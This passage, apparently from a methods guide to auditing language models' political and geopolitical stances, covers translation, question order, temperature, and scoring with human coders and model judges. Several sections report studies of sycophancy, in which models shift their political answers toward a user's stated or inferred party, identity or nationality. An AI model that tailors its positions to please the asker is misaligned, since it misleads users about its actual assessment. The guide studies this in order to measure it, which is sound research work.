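The third step measures how much the choice of translation affects the results. In the running example, the gap between English and Chinese is 0.8. If two Chinese translations of the same questions differ by 0.1 on average, the choice of translation probably explains little of the gap. If they differ by 0.6, the auditor can't yet attribute the gap to language. Automatic checks are a weaker substitute, and Chupilkin acknowledges that they do not establish that translations mean the same thing.

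The answers need the same care. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tests models on each dispute in the languages of both parties, such as Turkish and Greek for the Aegean islands. The languages are well chosen, but the study machine-translates the questions and translates the answers into English before scoring them. Either step could soften or sharpen a position. An auditor who must work this way can have a fluent reader score some of the original answers and compare those scores with the scores for the translations.

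A prompt in Chinese can use simplified or traditional characters, and the choice suggests where the asker lives. Lim and Röttger used the simplified characters of mainland China, while *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* used the traditional characters of Taiwan.

### The implied asker

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to want. It complicates measurement because the score then depends partly on who seems to be asking. Similarly, an interviewer's apparent views or background can affect how people answer a survey.

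Audits often mix up several ways of bringing a country into the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) separates four:

- asking in a country's language, with no other cue
- stating that the user comes from the country
- telling the model to answer as a person from the country
- asking the model to predict what such a person would answer

Only the first two measure how a model treats ordinary users. The third measures role-play, and the fourth knowledge of public opinion. A model that can imitate a Chinese patriot perfectly may still give Chinese and American users the same answer.

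The strongest evidence that the asker matters comes from Törnberg and Schimmel, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They collected 30,990 answers from six models to three political questionnaires and changed only a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, they measured how often a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans:

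| Stated asker | Questions closer to Democrats, range over six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, which put all six models on the Republican side, while the progressive asker raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a finer measure, the average distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

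Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this asymmetry to what the models assume about the asker when the prompt doesn't identify one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models gave a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker was identified as progressive and 19% when identified as conservative. On this reading, the models already assume a left-leaning asker in a standard audit, so identifying the asker as progressive changes their answers little, and part of the measured lean comes from adapting answers to the assumed asker.

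The rival reading is that the default lean is real and the conservative cue overrides it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under ordinary audit prompts and don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it. Some of their follow-up results support this reading more than their title suggests. When the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", answers moved away from the Democrats by only about 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from the models trying to please an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed more of it. The models also rated the default asker's ideology at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

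The conservative sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could read it as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers argue that this can't be the whole explanation, but they expect it contributes. The experiment shows that a partisan cue can reverse an audit's result, but it is still unclear how much of the default lean comes from accommodation.

### Identity, opinion and vocabulary

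An auditor who varies the asker has to choose what the asker reveals. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models 450 US policy dilemmas. They described the user's political type, had the user state an opinion, or did both, and scored the answers from -10 (left) to +10 (right). Kimi K2.5's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning types differed by 15.8 points, but it moved slightly against users who stated an opinion. Llama 3.3 responded more to stated opinions (a gap of 10.3 points) than to identity (4.6 points). Across the 13 models, those more sensitive to one cue tended to be less sensitive to the other (a rank correlation of -0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would have missed how strongly Kimi responds to identity.

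Word choice can reveal an asker's political leanings even when the asker doesn't state them. *Framing the Narrative* asked the same questions with terms that different political camps prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. In a question about Taiwan, "reunification" and "annexation" could have a similar effect, so an auditor should keep such words out of the main questions and test them separately.

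A harmless control topic helps show whether a model that gives every asker the same answer is able to adapt at all. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems and randomly assigned the user's political identity. Five of the six held firm on climate change and Nazism, but all six accommodated the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the five didn't hold firm because they were unable to adapt.

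### Changing the asker's nationality

The experiments by Törnberg and Schimmel and by Fu and colleagues concern US party politics. A user's nationality is a different cue from their party, because being Chinese or American isn't a political opinion. Few studies have directly tested how a user's nationality affects a model's answers about international disputes, and the best one found a much smaller effect than the party experiments did.

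In that test, Abboud and colleagues gave seven models 128 of their paired conflict scenarios. They introduced the user as "a law student", a law student from the attacking country, or a law student from the country under attack. A judge model that couldn't see this introduction compared the answers. The researchers counted a shift towards the user's country as +1, a shift away from it as -1, and anything else as 0. The averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across models, and only the highest, for Qwen3.5-397B, was statistically significant. For that model, 21% of pairs shifted towards the user's country and 9% shifted away.

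Adding the user's nationality changed the answers by 2.1 to 4.2 points on the 15-point scale of unequal treatment, but rarely in a consistent direction. Both Qwen models judged an attack more leniently when the user came from the attacking country than when the user gave no nationality. No model became significantly harsher when the user came from the country under attack.

This is reassuring about the law student, but a model may have less room to accommodate the asker in legal analysis than when giving an opinion. The test was also only in English. A user who writes in Chinese and mentions living in Shanghai gives two cues at once, and no published audit of international disputes seems to separate their effects. The auditor can separate them by testing each nationality in each language.

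Auditors can also change the location a request comes from without editing the prompt. A provider can see roughly where a request comes from, and moderation of political content can differ by country even for the same model. Auditors who run all their questions from one country should name it and limit their claims to it, or repeat some questions through servers in other countries.

### When to average and when to report each setting

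The auditor should average over settings that are interchangeable for users, and report separately those that distinguish one group of users from another. The size of the difference doesn't decide this. Suppose the auditor in the running example makes three comparisons:

| What changes | Two mean scores | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | +0.5 and +0.3 | The average, +0.4, with the range |
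| Asker from the US or China, in English | +0.5 and +0.3 | Both scores and their difference |
| English or Chinese, no stated asker | +0.4 and -0.4 | Both scores and their difference |

The first two rows have the same numbers. Readers can tell which answer to expect from a difference between askers, but not from a difference between opening sentences. Even if the two askers had received identical scores, the result would be worth reporting, because readers are likely to wonder whether the scores depend on the asker.

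An average over languages is useful only if its weights match a real group of users. Suppose a model scores +0.4 in English and -0.4 in Chinese. If 90% of a product's users write in English and 10% in Chinese, the average score across users is 0.9 × 0.4 - 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.32. If the users are split equally, it is zero. The auditor can publish such an average and its weights next to the separate scores, but equal weights chosen for convenience don't represent any particular group of users.

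Reporting each language and asker separately multiplies the number of prompts. Two languages, three askers (none stated, American and Chinese) and ten instructions make 60 prompts for every question. An auditor can use fewer prompts by running the whole question set in each language with no stated asker, then testing the two stated askers on a random subset of the questions. The auditor should choose the main setting before seeing any scores, because one of the six combinations of language and asker may well show the lean someone hoped to find.

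## Controlling answer order, question order and temperature

A stance score can change depending on whether "agree" is listed above or below "disagree" and which question comes first. Readers may want to know which language a score comes from, but they rarely care about these orderings, so the auditor can vary them evenly to cancel most of their effect. Temperature needs different treatment because it changes how the model chooses an answer.

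### How a model chooses an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a number for every possible next token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

**p = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)**

Here z is the token's number and T is the *sampling temperature*. If the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "agree", the values of p for the permitted answers are the *answer probabilities*. A lower temperature gives the most probable answer a larger share. A model that picks "agree" 70% of the time and "disagree" 30% at temperature 1 picks "agree" 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

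Suppose the model in the running example answers as follows:

| Question | Answers at temperature 1 | Average | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +2 (80%), +1 (20%) | +1.8 | +2 |
| Chip export controls | +1 (60%), 0 (40%) | +0.6 | +1 |
| South China Sea | +1 (40%), 0 (60%) | +0.4 | 0 |
| Tariffs | +1 (20%), 0 (80%) | +0.2 | 0 |
| Role of the dollar | 0 (10%), -1 (80%), -2 (10%) | -1.0 | -1 |
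| Mean | | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Greedy decoding makes the model give the same answer every time, but it also rounds each average to the most common answer. The mean stays at +0.4 only because the rounding errors happen to cancel. The variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.3, which widens the 95% confidence interval for the model's average stance from [-0.84, +1.64] to [-1.02, +1.82].

For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a true/false test where the model's average scores on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding triples the variance between questions. In another, it moves the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. He suggests calculating each question's average score directly from the answer probabilities, if the provider reveals them and the model doesn't need to reason in writing first.

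A model's answer probabilities differ from the shares of people who give each answer in a survey. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) put pairs of yes/no questions to a small Qwen model and found probabilities close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs. When probabilities are that extreme, changing the temperature makes little difference, and a 99% probability of "agree" indicates which answer the model picks but very little about how strongly it leans.

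### Why a repeated prompt is not a new question

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests in a batch, and that the other requests can slightly alter the calculation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) adds that these differences compound over a long text. *GYROval* cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. Short answers vary less, and in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of political science judgments, 493 repeated comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

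Repeating a prompt measures this chance variation but adds no information about other issues. *GYROval* ran most of its models 30 times on each of 225 scenarios. Counting the 6,750 answers per model as separate questions would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

A high reliability figure can hide this problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend, measures reliability by comparing real differences between prompts with the noise between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across different questions, reliability was 0.84 with one run and 0.96 with five. Across five versions of a single question put to Gemini, it was only 0.27 with five runs. Different questions get such different answers that one run is enough to tell them apart, but the answers to versions of one question differ so little that noise hides the difference. A reliability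 of 0.96 therefore means that the auditor would get similar scores by asking the same questions again, but other questions could still give a different average.

### Balancing the answer options

Swapping the order of the options usually changes a model's answers more than repeating the same question does. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the two options changed the winner in 8.5% to 8.8% of comparisons, while an identical repeat changed it in 1.4%. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average moved very little. Other models have a stronger preference for options in a particular position. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models, but effects of up to 23.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini on yes/no questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.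 On the scale from -2 to +2, that would be 0.8, or twice the lean in the running example.

Adding questions doesn't remove an order effect if they all list the options in the same order. *GYROval* kept the order fixed after a pilot found no substantial effect, but the records of that pilot omit its size and the models it used. The value that raises the score was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios that could be classified automatically, so a model that merely prefers second options would score higher. The researchers plan to repeat part of the test with the order balanced. Their review of earlier work reports that telling a model the order is random does not remove the preference.

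Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, use a more thorough remedy. Their questionnaire has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", each labelled with a letter or number. They reverse the order of the answers, the order of the labels, or both. The table shows what three bad habits would produce under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Always picks the first option | Always picks "A" | Always agrees strongly |
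|---|---|---|---|
| Original | strongly disagree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Answers reversed | strongly agree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | strongly disagree | strongly agree | strongly agree |
| Both reversed | strongly agree | strongly disagree | strongly agree |

A model that always picks the first option, or always picks "A", gives each extreme answer twice, so its scores average to the middle of the scale. The rearrangement doesn't affect a model that always agrees, so the auditor still needs reversed statements.

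The questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, which scores respondents from -10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). In the original arrangement, a model that always picked the first option would score 0.0 on the economic and +4.36 on the social axis, so it would look clearly authoritarian even if its answers had nothing to do with the statements.

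Debevc and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of social statements, 43 against 18. The direction of the statements seems to matter more. Agreeing counts as left-wing on half the economic statements and right-wing on the rest, so a constant answer cancels out. The social statements split 12 to 31, and the 19 extra statements in one direction, at about 0.24 points each, add up to roughly 4.5, close to the 4.36 observed. A geopolitical question set can be even more lopsided. If all five statements in the running example favour the United States and "strongly agree" always comes first, a model that always picks the first option scores +2.

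Balancing answer order cancels a model's preference for a position on average but doesn't remove it from individual answers. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten options and placed each option in every position about equally often. When the models chose the response typical of Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. The models still favored the first position, but this helped every option about equally.

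The auditor should also keep answers that change with the order. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare pairs of countries on traits such as how democratic they are, showing each pair in both orders. About 80% of the choices were consistent, and the main test used only those. That is reasonable for finding changes in firm preferences, but in a stance audit, dropping the inconsistent choices would exaggerate how often a model takes sides. Bladon and Bent's coherence filter tends to have the same effect.

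With a fixed budget, balancing the order across runs is better than repeating one order. *GYROval* cites an experiment that compared the two approaches at the same cost. Balancing the order modestly raised agreement with human judges, from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

Debevc and colleagues put the test's 62 statements to eight open-weight models: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). They used 14 languages and varied the introduction, the instruction, the type of answer label, the arrangement of the options, and whether the statement or the options came first. They also had the models answer in five political roles, such as left-libertarian or centrist, and varied the description of each role.

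These settings combine into 134,400 possible prompt versions per role. The researchers instead drew 300 with *Latin hypercube sampling*, which uses each value of a setting about equally often. Each language appeared about 21 times and each arrangement of the options about 75 times. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision and read the answer probabilities directly, so random sampling of answers did not affect the scores.

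When given no role, the larger models leaned left and libertarian. Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The wording of the instruction and the format of the answers also mattered, while numerical precision had little effect in the larger models. Changing the language rarely changed the relative positions of the roles, and less common languages such as Slovenian moved the scores about as much as French or German. The researchers therefore treat the language effect mainly as measurement drift. They did not vary the user's country, so they can't tell whether a shift came from translation or from the model adjusting to a particular public.

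The study's method applies to a geopolitical audit better than its results do. The Political Compass Test does not measure whether a model leans toward China or the United States, it dates from 2001, and all eight models tested are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The 0.8-point language effect on economic and social questions is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect on questions about Taiwan.

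### When a score near zero reflects random answers

Balancing the options makes random guessing hard to distinguish from neutrality, because both now score near zero. The smallest Gemma scored near zero with or without a role, so an auditor might have called it centrist.

Its individual answers show otherwise. Without a role, its most common answer to 79% of the economic statements was a "strongly" option, but those answers were split evenly between left and right. The split stayed even when the researchers told it to answer as a left-winger or a right-winger. Without a role, 71% of the largest Gemma's economic answers pointed left. When told to answer as a centrist, it chose "strongly" options 21% of the time instead of 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

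An auditor who finds a score near zero should therefore look at the individual answers behind it. Consistently neutral answers suggest neutrality, while answers that change whenever the options change order suggest guessing or a preference for a position in the list. *GYROval* recommends reporting the share of questions on which the model's choice changes, since a question about values has no correct answer to check against.

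The auditor can also ask the model to answer as a Chinese official and then as an American one. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score on the economic axis moved from -2.73 to -7.42 when it answered as a Marxist and to +6.94 when it answered as a supporter of free markets, so it was clearly responding to the statements. If a model's score hardly changes between the two roles, a score of zero probably means that the model can't do the test.

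### Why temperature zero can look stable

Debevc and colleagues split the total variance of a score into two parts. *Answer randomness* is how much the score would vary if the model answered the same prompt repeatedly, averaged over all the prompt versions. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much the expected score varies between versions.

The South China Sea question shows how temperature shifts variance from one part to the other. Suppose the original wording gives "agree" a probability of 40% and a neutral answer 60%, and a second wording reverses these figures:

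| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, original wording | +0.4 | 0 |
| Average score, second wording | +0.6 | +1 |
| Answer randomness | 0.24 | 0 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(The prompt sensitivity here is calculated by dividing by two, because these are the only two wordings.) At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer on every run, so an auditor who tries only one wording sees no variation. But a small change in wording now moves the score by a whole point instead of 0.2. The uncertainty is as large as before, but the auditor can no longer detect it by repeating runs.

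When the scores of the four largest models were recalculated for temperatures from 0 to 2, lower temperatures reduced answer randomness and increased prompt sensitivity, while the total stayed roughly flat. The shift was large for Qwen and small for Gemma, whose probabilities were already more extreme.

They prefer temperature 1 because it doesn't inflate prompt sensitivity. They also write that it maximizes the political signal, meaning the distance between the average scores of the different roles, but in their own curves the signal falls steadily as the temperature rises. For most audits, the temperature that users get is a better choice. The developers' recommended settings, which Debevc and colleagues used when the models wrote full answers, were 1.0 for Gemma 3 and 0.6 or 0.7 for Qwen 3.

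Temperature often has little effect on average results. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the models' average agreement with people's political choices only from 0.542 to 0.540, though some finer measures changed more. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the temperature of one Llama model made a significant difference in 8 of 150 tests (5%), about what chance alone would produce. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the task, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, did so in 22 of 60 (37%). An auditor with a limited budget should therefore test several wordings and tasks before testing several temperatures.

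### How earlier questions affect later ones

Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. When the question about each man came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. When it came second, the figures were 57% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

A language model's earlier answers can have a similar effect, because they remain in the text it reads before answering again. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote a "yes" or "no" into the model's previous turn and measured how it changed the answer to a different question on the same subject. In one pair, the first question was whether chess is a sport and the second was whether it is mainly a hobby. Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer influenced the second. The direction depended on the pair, so an auditor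 can't remove the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

Question order changed the estimates for all four models tested in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing. It had no detectable effect on the human participants, but the study did not directly test the difference between models and people. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept a question fixed, changed what came before it, and found that a Llama model tended to repeat earlier refusals and sycophantic answers. A refusal on Tiananmen could therefore make a model more likely to refuse a later question about tariffs.

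Asking each question in a new conversation prevents all of this, as long as the chatbot's memory of past chats is off. If the auditor has to put many questions in one prompt, randomizing their order for each run spreads the effect across the questions.

### Thirty days with five chatbots

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how much answers vary when the auditor controls almost nothing. He used the ordinary chat interfaces of five configurations: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet, and Claude Opus at high and at maximum effort. Twice a day for 30 days, each configuration judged 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments. The models scored the actions from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States.

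Each prompt listed all the actions or all the reforms. The two runs on any day used the same order in new chats, and the order changed every day. The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same action:

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, same order | 0.27 to 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, next day, new order | 0.08 to 0.20 more |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
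| The two Opus settings, same day | 0.38 |

Vasilyev attributes the increase on the next day mainly to the new order. One more day of news should hardly change a judgment of something a president did years ago, and the increase appeared in every chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but the order changed only when the day did, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Using a different order for the second run of each day would have separated them.

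These are differences between single answers, but the broad results were much steadier. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs in only about 4% of same-day comparisons. For every chatbot except Mistral, the difference between its own answers grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days.

Mistral was one of three cases in which the service itself changed without a clear notice to users:

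- **Mistral:** in the middle of the month, its interface moved to a new version. Its comments became about three to four times longer, and the average size of its action scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50.
- **Claude Sonnet:** on six days, it reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January. On those days, its comments were 16% longer and it expected smaller effects from the reforms, but its scores for the presidents' actions changed little.
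- **Claude Opus:** on five days in the week before the release of its successor, both settings moved towards zero. The share of actions scored exactly zero, normally no more than 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself showed any change.

An auditor who tested Opus only on those five days would have found a more neutral model than one who tested it a week later. The study covers US policy in English, with one prompt for each list, so the size of such shifts on international disputes is unknown. Some evidence suggests that chance variation is large there too. Vasilyev cites an audit of three chatbots on disinformation about the war in Ukraine, in which the accuracy of responses changed between new chats for up to 53% of prompts.

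### A procedure for runs and settings

A sound default is to ask each question in a new conversation and run it four times, once with each arrangement of answers and labels. If the options have no labels, two orders are enough, each run twice. The auditor then averages the four scores, checks how often the model picks the first option, and counts the questions on which the model's choice changes with the order.

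Four runs of each question are usually enough for an overall average. In the running example, the variance between runs is 0.2 and the variance between questions is 1. Averaging four runs reduces the 0.2 to 0.05, after which adding questions helps far more than adding runs. A claim about one question needs more runs. The Taiwan answers have a variance of 0.16, so the standard error of that score is 0.20 with four runs and 0.09 with 20. A pilot with ten runs of some of the questions will show whether a particular model's answers vary more between runs than in this example.

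The auditor should use the product's normal temperature, or the developer's recommended one, and repeat a sample of the questions at another setting if the software allows it. Some providers don't. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In that case, the auditor should write "temperature not disclosed" and record what is visible:

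- the date and time of each run, and the country it came from
- the product, the type of account and the exact model name shown
- the effort or reasoning setting, and whether web search and memory were on
- the full prompt and answer, including refusals
- the model's stated knowledge cutoff, which can reveal a change even though it is not a reliable identifier

To detect model changes that leave no visible trace, the auditor can spread the audit over at least two weeks, test all the models on the same days, and repeat about ten fixed questions each day. If the scores on these questions jump and stay at the new level, they should report the periods before and after the jump separately, as if the results came from two different models.

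## Scoring and combining the answers

Ratings and forced choices are recorded as numbers or letters, but a coder, either a person or another model, has to read each open answer and place it on the scale. Either kind of coder can misread an answer, and asking the tested model again does not correct a misreading.

Suppose the model in the running example writes that export controls on chips slow China's military, but also cost American firms sales and push China to make its own chips. One coder might read this as mild support for the controls and score it +1, while another might read it as balanced and score it 0. The auditor therefore needs written scoring rules, for example that an answer scores +1 only if it gives both sides and then concludes in favour of the United States. Coders should also work separately and not know which model wrote the answer, because a coder who expects a Chinese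 model to favour China may read that bias into its answers.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders score the model's open answers to the five questions:

| Question | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +1 | +1 |
| Chip export controls | 0 | +1 |
| South China Sea | 0 | 0 |
| Tariffs | 0 | 0 |
| Role of the dollar | -1 | -1 |

They agree on four answers out of five, or 80%. *Krippendorff's alpha* adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance:

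**alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a numerical scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared gap between two scores for the same answer. Here the scores differ on only one of the five answers, by one point, so the average is 1/5 = 0.2. To get the expected disagreement, the auditor pools all ten scores and averages the squared gap over all 45 possible pairs, which gives 49/45, or 1.09. Alpha is 1 - 0.2/1.09 = 0.82. Another version of alpha counts every disagreement equally, whether it is one point or four, and gives 0.71 for the same scores. An auditor should say which version they used.

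The adjustment matters most when nearly all answers get the same score. Suppose two coders score the same 100 answers. Each marks five as favouring the United States and gives the rest 0, but they pick different ones. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet alpha is -0.05, because they never agree on which answers take a side.

In Lim and Röttger's audit, alpha between human coders was 0.772 for English texts and 0.761 for Chinese texts. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 are good enough for tentative conclusions. People can evidently score political essays fairly consistently, and about as well in Chinese as in English.

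Alpha measures how closely the coders agree, not whether they are right. If both coders in the table had scored every answer one point higher, the gaps between their scores would be the same and alpha would still be 0.82. Two American coders who share a view of what counts as neutral can agree perfectly and still score every answer too far towards China.

### Using a model as the judge

Few auditors can pay people to read tens of thousands of essays, so most use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. Lim and Röttger's judge reached a *macro-F1* of 0.813 against human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. For example, if the judge gives +1 to 50 answers, people give +1 to 60, and 40 answers are in both groups, the F1 score for +1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two totals,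 or 80/110 = 0.73.

Macro-F1 and alpha are different measures, so 0.813 does not mean that the judge is more consistent than the people. Macro-F1 also ignores the size and direction of each error. A judge that sometimes confuses +1 with +2 can get the same score as one that sometimes confuses -2 with +2. Two judges can also get the same score when their errors favour opposite countries.

The direction of the errors is what matters most in a stance audit. Suppose the judge scores every answer 0.3 points too far towards the United States. The model's open answers really average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the judge's scores come out at their expected average of +0.3, the auditor gets these intervals:

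| Questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | -0.58 to +1.18 |
| 50 | +0.10 to +0.50 |
| 500 | +0.24 to +0.36 |

Asking more questions narrows the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias. The interval is wide enough to include the right answer with five questions, but not with 500.

To measure a judge's lean, the auditor can have people score a random sample of the answers, subtract their scores from the judge's, and average the differences, keeping the sign. If the judge scores 100 answers 0.3 points higher than people do on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the lean is 0.18 to 0.42. The auditor can subtract 0.3 from the overall score, but the final interval must include the uncertainty in that correction. Checking the difference separately for each topic, language and model is useful because a judge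 may lean only on answers about Taiwan, or only on answers from its own developer's models.

In another check, the auditor writes some short answers, copies each one with the two countries swapped, and has the judge score both versions. An even-handed judge gives the two versions opposite scores, such as +0.7 and -0.7. If the originals average +1.0 and the copies average -0.4, the judge's lean is half the sum of those averages, or +0.3. This check needs no human scores, but it only works for answers that remain believable after the swap.

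Using several judges from different developers helps if their leans differ, because some of the errors cancel. It does not help with a lean they all share, and models trained on much of the same text may well share one, so the human sample is still necessary.

### How expert surveys combine coders

Political scientists have dealt with similar problems for decades. They can't look up how independent a country's courts are or where a party stands on European integration, so they ask several specialists and combine their judgments. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey does this for the positions of political parties in Europe. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, does it for political institutions around the world. For example, V-Dem's specialists rate freedom from political killings on a five-point scale from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically)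 to 4 (such killings do not exist).

V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question for each country and year. It usually recruits seven or more, because some never start or don't finish. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, report an average of 5.1 experts for each country and survey topic in the latest release. Each expert works alone and states how confident they are in each rating. At least three of every five experts should normally be citizens or permanent residents of the country, to guard against a purely Western view of it.

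Panels sometimes fall short of the target. In its 2025 codebook, V-Dem strongly advises against using the estimate for any year in which a country has three or fewer ratings on a question. With so few experts, the departure of one can change the estimate significantly even if nothing in the country has changed. For some groups of questions, V-Dem removes results based on fewer than three experts.

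Five experts are enough to reveal disagreement. V-Dem publishes a range with each estimate, and the range widens when experts disagree. For example, V-Dem gives the United States 0.57 for 2025 on its Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, with a 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62. A 95% interval, the kind used in the running example, would be about twice as wide.

### From a perception to a score

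V-Dem does not simply average its experts' ratings. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe a statistical model with two steps. In the first, the coder forms an impression of the case:

**perception = true value + error**

In the second, the coder turns this impression into one of the options on the scale. Every coder has personal *thresholds*, the points at which one option gives way to the next. Someone whose threshold between 0 and +1 lies at 0.5 gives 0 to an answer they perceive as +0.4 and +1 to one they perceive as +0.6. Together, the two steps give the chance that a coder chooses a particular score:

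**p = F((upper threshold - true value) / s) - F((lower threshold - true value) / s)**

Here s is the typical size of the coder's errors, and F is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. This is an *item response model*, a kind of model that comes from educational testing, where it separates pupils' ability from the difficulty of questions.

Two coders can disagree because they perceive an answer differently or because they read the scale differently. The second is called *differential item functioning*. Suppose both coders correctly perceive an answer's position as +1.0. Coder A gives +1 to anything between +0.5 and +1.5, while Coder B gives +1 only to positions of +1.2 or higher. A then records +1 and B records 0.

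Now suppose that both coders use A's thresholds but differ in reliability, with a typical error of 0.25 for A and 1 for B. A scores the answer +1 about 95% of the time. B does so only 38% of the time, and about 7% of the time gives it a negative score, as if it favoured China.

The model estimates each coder's thresholds and adjusts for them, so a strict coder can be as useful as a lenient one. It gives less weight to a coder whose errors are large, because no adjustment can recover what that coder should have seen. Identical scores can mislead because five coders who all give +1 may have perceived anything from +0.5 to +1.5, or a wider range if their thresholds differ.

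Estimating thresholds requires cases that several coders have rated. This is difficult for V-Dem because most experts know only one country. If the experts on one country give it low ratings, the country may be repressive or the experts may be strict. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country, and about 12% of its experts have done so. It also uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate without special knowledge.

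An auditor can create this overlap much more easily, by giving every coder the same 50 answers before dividing up the rest. In the running example, the English and Chinese scores differ by 0.8. Without overlap, if one group of coders scored the English answers and another the Chinese ones, part of that gap could come from the groups using different thresholds, even if coders within each group agreed closely. The best remedy is to have bilingual coders score answers in both languages.

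The coders' nationality may also affect the scores. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings, and only country of origin did so consistently. Experts rated their own countries more harshly. Nobody knows whether American and Chinese coders would show a similar pattern when scoring a model's answers, and an audit would need coders from both countries to test this.

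V-Dem also has a rule about repeated ratings that applies to audits. An expert can assign one rating to several decades by dragging the mouse across them. If the model counted each year as a separate judgment, experts who agreed about a long period without change would look very reliable. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat any period in which no expert changes their rating as a single observation. They admit that this is probably too cautious, but they would rather overstate the uncertainty than understate it. An auditor who counts 100 runs of the Taiwan question as 100 questions makes the error this rule prevents.

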